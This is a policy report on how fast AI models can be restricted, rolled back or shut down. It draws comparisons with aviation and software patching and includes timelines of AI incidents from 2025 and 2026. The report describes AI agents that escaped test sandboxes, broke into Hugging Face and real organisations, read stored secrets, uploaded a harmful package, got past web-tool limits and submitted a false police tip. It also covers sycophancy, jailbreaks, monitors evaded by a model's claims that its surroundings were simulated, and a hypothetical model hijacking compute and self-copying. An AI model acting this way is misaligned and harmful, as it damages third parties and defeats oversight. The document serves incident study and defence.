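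The longest delay was the 29 days before the order, when the affected aircraft kept flying while Airbus looked for the cause of the JetBlue incident. EASA could have grounded them all immediately, as regulators did with the 737 MAX, but that would have been hard to justify after one incident without deaths. EASA had to know that the newer software was at fault before it could order a much cheaper rollback, and it relied on Airbus to establish that.

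### What gives an order its force

Federal agencies fixed 54% of their most urgent flaws within a week, while airlines fixed 98% of their aircraft in three days. The airlines had the easier job, but their regulators were also better able to enforce repairs. Regulators know who operates each aircraft, and an airline loses money every hour an aircraft is grounded. CISA can order an agency to disconnect a vulnerable server, but someone has to find it first.

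The clearest effect of government authority was faster decisions, through CISA's catalogue and EASA's directive. It also sped up repair, modestly for federal agencies and probably more for aircraft. The FBI's operation sped up containment, but only on a few hundred servers whose owners had failed to act.

The private sector still did most of the work of noticing and diagnosing problems, and companies wrote the fixes that these orders enforced. Users can't follow an order to patch until the software's maker releases the patch. In the ten weeks before the PHP2Shell fix was released, CISA could have ordered agencies to disconnect their servers but not to patch them.

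## What can an AI developer switch off, restrict or roll back?

Regulators could order repairs to aircraft and servers, but each owner still had to carry them out. Most AI models can be fixed without that step. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and most leading developers keep their weights private on servers they own or rent. Users send questions over the internet to those servers, where the model runs, and get back only its answers. Other companies' apps usually reach the model the same way, through a connection called an API.

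The developer controls several steps in the handling of each request. One program checks which account sent the request and whether that account has used up its allowance. A safeguard classifier, which is a smaller AI system, may block a dangerous request or answer. A setting determines which version of the model replies.

If the developer changes any of these, the change applies to everyone's next request without users having to install anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point that the host of a closed model, whose weights are private, can roll out a fix to all users at once. Updating a large service may still take time, but far less than the 17 days that Qualys's customers took on average to repair each copy of Log4j they found.

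### Five ways to restrict a model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, turned this central control into a plan for emergencies, based on how security teams handle break-ins. A deployment correction is any step by which a developer limits or withdraws a model already in use. They describe five kinds:

| What the developer limits | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved customers |
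| Frequency of use | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Capabilities or features | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory of a conversation, stop customers from retraining the model |
| Use cases | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and using other tools |
| All use (shutdown) | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers or delete it |

A developer can combine these measures, for example by keeping a model available to emergency services while withdrawing it from everyone else.

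A developer can also roll back to an earlier model, but that model may have the same fault. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and doesn't restore previous models until it has checked whether they could do the same.

The plan has four phases: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Another scenario, about misuse, shows how they fit together:

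- Preparation: "Company A" has instructions for cases where users push a model into dangerous new uses. It also keeps a list of customers who must not lose access.
- Monitoring: After a long safe period, the company lets users send more requests per hour. AI agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now keep working. Journalists discover that opposition forces are using them to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security team learns of the campaign from the press.
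- Execution: The team calls an emergency meeting and restores a limit on requests for everyone except the listed customers. It informs its customers, government agencies and other developers.
- Follow-up: The company identifies the attackers and adds further restrictions. This takes several months, after which it lifts the limit.

The company can contain the campaign quickly because it only has to change a setting to limit requests. But it is slow to notice the campaign, which journalists spot first even though the company has records of every request. The limit also inconveniences thousands of innocent users, and the attackers could continue at a slower pace until the company finds their accounts.

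Waiting for a decision can also delay a shutdown. The hijacking scenario takes place at night, when the chief executive and head of security are asleep, so the night-shift leader orders the shutdown under rules agreed in advance. By then an automatic cut-off has suspended most users' access, because users marked more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory.

Even an automatic cut-off can trip late. At first, about 15% of the model's responses are faulty, but people see only a tenth of those because software uses the rest. If the 3% threshold refers to all responses, complaints can reach only 1.5% of responses at this point, and the cut-off can't trip until the share of faulty responses doubles to 30%.

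Ee and colleagues found that the voluntary safety commitments leading companies made to the White House in July 2023 left significant gaps in monitoring and incident response after a model's release. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 was more specific. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately, Anthropic would take interim steps such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one. Anthropic promised to act promptly but set no deadline in hours or days.

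### Which steps are easier than in software?

Central control makes containment much easier, but an AI model may be harder to repair than ordinary software. Programmers can often trace a software fault to particular lines of code, as with CrowdStrike's crash, which came from a missing value and a missing check. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, so there is usually no faulty line to correct.

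Developers can train a model further so that it refuses certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers the model away from dangerous answers but may not remove its ability to produce them. The developer also has to test whether the training worked and whether it caused new problems. In the meantime, a filter can limit the harm, as web filters did for Log4Shell, with the same risk that attackers will find a way around it.

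*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that a software patch protects people only after someone validates, maintains and deploys it and users adopt it. For a hosted model, deployment and adoption are nearly automatic, but validation may take longer.

| Stage | Software on customers' machines | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The maker often can't see attacks | The developer can see requests, but harmful ones may look ordinary |
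| Deciding | The maker can usually confirm that a flaw exists | People may disagree about whether an answer is a fault |
| Containing | Each owner acts, unless the maker has a fast update channel | One change covers every user |
| Repairing | Writing the patch is often quick, installing it everywhere is slow | Retraining and testing may be slow, installation is quick |
| Recovering | Owners restore their systems | Victims still have to undo any harm outside the model |

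A developer that records every request may still be slow to notice a problem, because a popular model generates far more data than people can read. The developer therefore needs automatic alerts, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff learn to ignore alerts when too many are false. If false alarms also trigger restrictions, customers lose a working service for no reason.

### How outsiders report a fault

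Developers don't find every fault themselves, so researchers and users need somewhere to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems belonging to AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many researchers they spoke to didn't know which systems existed or which one to use. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

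Most forms asked for the model's name but not for other details developers need, such as its version and whether the person used it through a website, an API or another company's product. According to Longpre and colleagues, the confusion contributes to a habit of posting jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) on social media.

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so whoever finds it has to contact each company separately. If they tell only one, the others may stay vulnerable.

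In 2025 Longpre and others proposed adapting coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI, with standard reports, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared way of sending reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI implements the standard reports and the shared way of sending them. Its form has six required questions and produces a report that the finder can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but has not yet measured whether the form gets flaws fixed sooner.

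Software disclosure practices don't fit AI perfectly. A version of Log4j either contains the flaw or doesn't, whereas a model might give a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts. Users also can't always tell when a developer has changed a hosted model. If it changes after a report, the person who reported the fault may be unable to reproduce it.

Embargoes should work better for a hosted model than they did for PHP. Publishing the PHP fix revealed the flaws, and users still had to install it. The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user before anyone publishes it. But if a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, they all need to fix it before publication. For models that people have downloaded, no publication date is completely safe, because some copies will never receive the fix.

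### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that after release, the developer can't monitor everyone who uses the model, ban them, update the safeguards on their copies or withdraw the model. Users can also remove built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that websites such as Hugging Face, a large online library of models, can take a model down. This makes it harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't delete existing copies.

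The developer therefore has to find dangerous faults before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). But testing is often limited. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four testing practices the paper recommends, and most followed none.

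Open-weight models also limit what a developer achieves by withdrawing a closed one, because people may soon be able to download something similar. Recent estimates of how far they lag behind closed models include:

- General ability: Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December 2026.
- Length of tasks: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.
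- General ability and hacking: CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier. At hacking, it matched one from four months earlier.
- Hacking: AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- Hacking, with a newer model: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases that estimate on GLM-5.3.
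- Finding and fixing software flaws: *SoK* (2026), a review of research in this field, puts the lag on benchmarks at about eight months.

These estimates use different tests and models, so the range of three to eight months doesn't show a trend. AISI's comparison with its own earlier results is better evidence that the gap in hacking ability has narrowed.

Suppose open-weight models are five months behind closed ones, and a developer withdraws a dangerous closed model two months after releasing it. A downloadable model with similar abilities might appear three months later. The withdrawal still gives defenders those three months to fix the flaws that such a model could find. If the developer takes four months to notice the danger, defenders have only one month.

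The real delay could be shorter or longer than this calculation suggests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the lag between release dates differs from the time people take to switch models or carry out an attack. An average lag in general ability is also a poor guide to one particular danger, because an open-weight model could be far behind in most subjects and almost level in the one that worries the developer.

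Open-weight models are already part of many products. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. In November the Republican chairmen of the US House's Homeland Security and China committees published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

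Airbnb told the investigators that customised Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, longer than several of the estimated gaps between open and closed models. If someone found a serious fault in that model, DoorDash could switch it off immediately but might have to do without the service until a replacement was ready.

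This is much like the problem with Log4j, where organisations didn't know which of their products contained the flawed component. The chairmen recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Similar lists did little to help find Log4j, so this one would help only if companies kept it complete and searchable.

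The chairmen are campaigning for American alternatives to Chinese models, and their main worry is dependence on Beijing. Recall is a separate issue, because an American developer can't withdraw its open-weight models from users' machines either. The figures from Airbnb and DoorDash are still useful evidence of how deeply companies have built such models into their services.

The lack of a central off switch is an advantage for some users. AISI notes that a developer can't change or discontinue a model that people run themselves. Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also slow down defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that when Hugging Face was investigating an attack in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

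Cloud companies could still stop some dangerous uses of open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues explain that most large-scale AI services run on rented computers, even when the model is open. A cloud company can find out which customer is running the model and cut off their access to the hardware, but it can't stop someone from running a smaller model on their own machine.

### Other limits on the off switch

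A thief who copies a closed model's weights can also run them out of the developer's reach. O'Brien and colleagues discuss the possibility, hypothetical when they wrote, of a model copying itself onto outside computers. In either case, shutting down the developer's own service or restoring an earlier version wouldn't affect the outside copy. Security before a theft therefore matters more than a fast response afterwards.

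Some partners, such as cloud companies, may legitimately run copies of a developer's model on their own servers for their own customers, and the developer's changes might not reach those copies automatically. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a record of everyone who hosts the model and writing contracts that oblige partners to follow the developer's decisions. With good preparation this should only delay containment, but a developer that has to negotiate during an emergency could lose days.

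A model is harder to shut down when customers depend on it. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after releasing it in 2022, before many businesses could build products on it. Withdrawing a model that helps run an ambulance service could endanger people. O'Brien and colleagues want customers who depend on a model to have a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

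Exempting essential customers avoids some of this damage, but attackers might take over those customers' accounts. In a third scenario, a company considers keeping its model available to approved customers during an attack and decides against it for this reason. Developers may also hesitate to shut down a model because they would lose money.

Switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done. If a user has circulated a dangerous design, disabling the user's account won't remove the copies. The problem is greater with AI agents, which can send messages, move money and change files. An agent that wrongly changed one customer record every ten seconds would damage 468 records in 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty file. The developer could stop the agent with a single command, but someone would still have to find and correct all 468 records. Stopping the agent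 halfway through a task might also leave other records incomplete.

Companies that use the AI can reduce this damage by keeping backups and requiring a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse. They have to set up these protections beforehand, because the developer usually can't add them to a customer's systems after an accident.

Models that a developer uses only internally should be the easiest to switch off, because no outside customers depend on them. But their faults may also be the hardest to notice. In each of O'Brien and colleagues' three scenarios, journalists, social media users or customers help reveal the problem, though in one the company's own monitoring detects it at about the same time. An internal model has no such outside observers, so employees or automatic monitoring have to detect the problem. Employees who rely on the model for their work may also have a reason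 to keep it running.

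## How quickly have AI developers noticed and stopped trouble?

A developer can restrict a hosted model for every user within hours, but only after its staff have noticed a problem and decided what to do. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to show how long these steps took in several incidents. In most of these incidents, noticing the problem took much longer than everything that followed.

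### An over-flattering ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning its answers focused too much on pleasing people. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported users' delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it could fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, a particular concern for users with mental health problems.

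Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their concern, and it released the update anyway. The trial was also poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery and would probably rate a flattering model well.

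OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a Tuesday post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users had the old version back and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day.

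The episode lasted about four days, while CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes. A crashed computer is obvious, but a user may see nothing wrong with a flattering answer, so the fault shows up only as a pattern across many conversations. OpenAI's rollback was also slower because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions.

OpenAI's rollback fixed the problem without requiring users to repair anything on their own computers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. But the rollback couldn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

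### Spies among the customers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a deliberate misuse of Claude, the company's family of AI models. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be part of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

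Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It was therefore deciding what to do and containing the campaign at the same time. The bans limited the harm before Anthropic knew the full extent of the campaign, but the hackers may have kept using accounts that it hadn't found yet.

It is unclear how long the campaign had been running before Anthropic noticed it, so the ten days cover only the later part of the response. The attackers had already broken into some organisations. Still, Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring and then warned others, as a first line of defence should. The public did not hear about it until 13 November, about two months after the detection.

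### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Developers measure how well their models can hack by giving them exercises in a closed-off test environment. A model that refuses to attack anything would reveal little about its abilities, so developers often switch off the usual safeguards and rely on the test environment to contain the model.

In July 2026, this containment failed at OpenAI. During a hacking test, AI agents running on two of its models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the online library of AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. One of the two models was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report gives an unusually detailed timeline of the incident.

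| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs reach the internet; around this time, an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
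| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

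OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice the escape on 8 July, but that count leaves out an earlier alert. It went off on 27 June, a day after agents first took control of the internal service. Staff traced it to the right test and saw that agents were using the service to leave each other messages. Counting from that alert, OpenAI took one day to notice and 22 days to decide to stop the test for good.

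The alert on 27 June came about two weeks before the break-in on 11 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported these early signals.

A short pause in June might only have delayed the break-in. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July and closed the holes it knew about, but agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests stopped until it understood what the agents were doing.

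Once inside Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. To stop them in that time, OpenAI would have had to notice the break-in, decide what to do and contain the agents. It had a better chance earlier, because the agents reached the internet three days before the break-in began. If OpenAI had noticed the escape within a day, it would have had about two days to stop them before the break-in.

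The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, only about 2% of the time since the escape, agents did serious damage to OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had sent the alert, and created an administrator account for themselves. One agent solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

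Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that everything using this family of models was off. On 29 July they found and shut down a little-used version they had missed.

According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team had already detected the break-in and stopped it on Hugging Face's servers by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI later stopped the activity at its source.

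### Searching old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July, two days after the announcement. Staff found signs of internet access that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day they had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in April.

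In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of starting to look, but the April runs had finished long before, so stopping protected only possible future victims. Each incident run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

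In one case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic learned about the incident only from its July review.

In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack by itself after inferring that the target was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic later replayed parts of the run.

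The July search also missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found test runs it had overlooked in that search. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in had gone unnoticed for at least six months, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read that many records, but AI reviewers can miss incidents too. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings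 were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

Other new monitors did better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in real time, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the known incidents. That is encouraging, but an incident is easier to detect with a monitor built after it happened, and the next one may look different.

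Anthropic said its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had also limited its first analysis. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, after a closer study, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The early report was still useful, because the affected organisations needed to know about the break-ins whatever had caused them.

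The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found another case in its own hacking tests of Mythos 5 and published a report on the tests on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its tests at the time, but has since stopped doing so. Anthropic published its detailed assessment on 23 October, 80 days after AISI's report.

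Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Models from four leading developers have now broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure shortened the time Anthropic took to notice its own cases. Without it, the April incident might have stayed unnoticed in the records much longer.

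### A false tip about a murder

Developers may be slowest to respond when a model does something small. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

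Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police hadn't known about it either. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam marking therefore limited the harm long before Anthropic or the police knew about the tip.

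*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, the company took at least 62 days to notice the tip and at most 19 more to inform the police, for a total of 81 days.

Submitting a false form sets off fewer alarms than a break-in because it uses the website in the normal way and doesn't crash anything. Anthropic may have missed cases like this one when it searched 481 million records because it was looking for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins.

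The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software.
- Submitting a sensitive form on a real website.
- Working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
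- Using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's web tool.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects. Some involved websites run by American federal, state or local agencies, so it notified each agency and briefed the White House. Here the government depended on Anthropic to learn that something had happened on its own websites.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is crude but effective, because a model without web access can't send a false tip, even one that a monitor wouldn't recognise as false. But it also makes the tests less realistic, so they may reveal less about how a model will behave once customers connect it to the web.

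### Where the time went

Each response time in the table runs from the start of the trouble. For the break-ins by OpenAI's models, that start is the escape on 8 July.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 2 days | Less than a day | About a day |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Unknown | About 10 days, together with carrying out | Accounts banned throughout |
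| OpenAI's hacking test, 2026 | 11½ days | 5½ hours | About a day for the test, 4 days for nearly all copies of the model |
| Anthropic's three incidents, 2026 | About 3 months for the earliest | Same day | Same day |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, 2026 | At least 6 months | Run already over | Run already over |
| False police tip, 2026 | Over 2 months | Under 3 weeks, together with carrying out | Web access cut by 9 October |

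Noticing the problem took about half of the total time for GPT-4o, around 90% for OpenAI's hacking test and nearly all for Anthropic's break-ins. Shutting the systems down faster would have saved little time in most of these cases. The main exception is OpenAI's hacking test. Its staff could have acted on the June alert, so better rules about when to stop a test might have saved more time than better alarms.

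The GPT-4o fault has the shortest known time to notice, and it is the only one in the table that ordinary users could see. Hundreds of millions of people were using the model, and many of them complained. Ordinary users couldn't see the hacking tests, and the developers had also switched off safeguards that might have alerted them. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the safeguard classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked its first three incidents.

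If that is right, developers should notice a similar attack made through a public product much sooner than the table suggests. But both companies reached these conclusions only after they understood the cases. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used a public product with its safeguards on, and some of their break-ins still succeeded.

Some outside evidence also suggests that monitoring is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR assessed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods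 would detect a higher risk.

METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other outsiders can't check these examples, but METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight, because it has seen more of the evidence than they have and did not simply reject Anthropic's conclusion.

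### The cases nobody can time

The table can include only incidents that someone noticed and made public. If a developer notices five of its ten incidents after an average of 20 days and never notices the other five, its published average will still be 20 days. Verizon's figures for repairing software flaws probably have a similar problem, because they seem to leave out unfinished repairs.

Reporting bias can also make developers look slower than they are, as it does in Perez's count of AI incidents, because they rarely report the dangerous requests they block immediately. Thousands of fast, successful responses may therefore be missing, along with an unknown number of failures.

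Developers also have a lot of freedom over what to publish. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI promised a framework, and in September it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

Until such standards exist, these times are not a fair way to rank developers. Anthropic has the longest delays in the table partly because it searched months of old records and published what it found, while a developer that never searched would have no slow cases to report.

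## What happened when the US government ordered two AI models restricted in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. In the incidents of 2025 and early 2026, developers had decided for themselves when to stop a model. Because the government forced this shutdown, it tests more directly than any earlier case whether a government can act as fast as a developer.

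Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. If someone could get past them, Fable 5 might give any user the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for the Glasswing partners.

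### From a voluntary system to an order

A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on powerful AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified.

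The order also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes this as an explicit bar on mandatory licensing, but the clause means only that the order doesn't create a power to require licences. A later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the administration used one of them ten days after the order was signed.

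| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | −7 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about a jailbreak | 2 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order | 3 |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline | 3 |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns to selected US organisations | 17 |
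| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | 21 |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 resumes | 22 |

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. They found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

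Amazon's researchers told Anthropic first, which is the recommended practice in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. But nobody had agreed how long Anthropic would have to respond. It had at most three days, while Project Zero's shortest deadline is seven.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June before the order arrived. Most of them spoke anonymously, and each side had reason to blame the other.

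Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act and that the company brushed them off. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had often clashed with Anthropic, publicly backed this account. He claimed that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to cooperate and that the administration then issued the controls reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). Another official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

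A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that there was a retreat or any refusal to fix a problem, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

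A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, but the order came almost three hours after that, so the officials did keep talking past their own deadline. The company's complaint about missing details also has some support, because the order, which Bloomberg later published, doesn't explain the danger.

The two sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no fault in Fable 5's safety systems. An official who had just asked for the model to be taken down could easily hear what an engineer would call an assessment as a refusal.

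Trust between the government and Anthropic was already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. A few weeks before the Fable 5 release, officials learned that a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China had access to an earlier version of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic ended the company's access soon after the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reported that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the order. The jailbreak may have prompted a decision some officials already wanted.

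### Why export law fitted badly

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a public rule. The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed this letter and didn't need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That is a large part of why the government could move so quickly.

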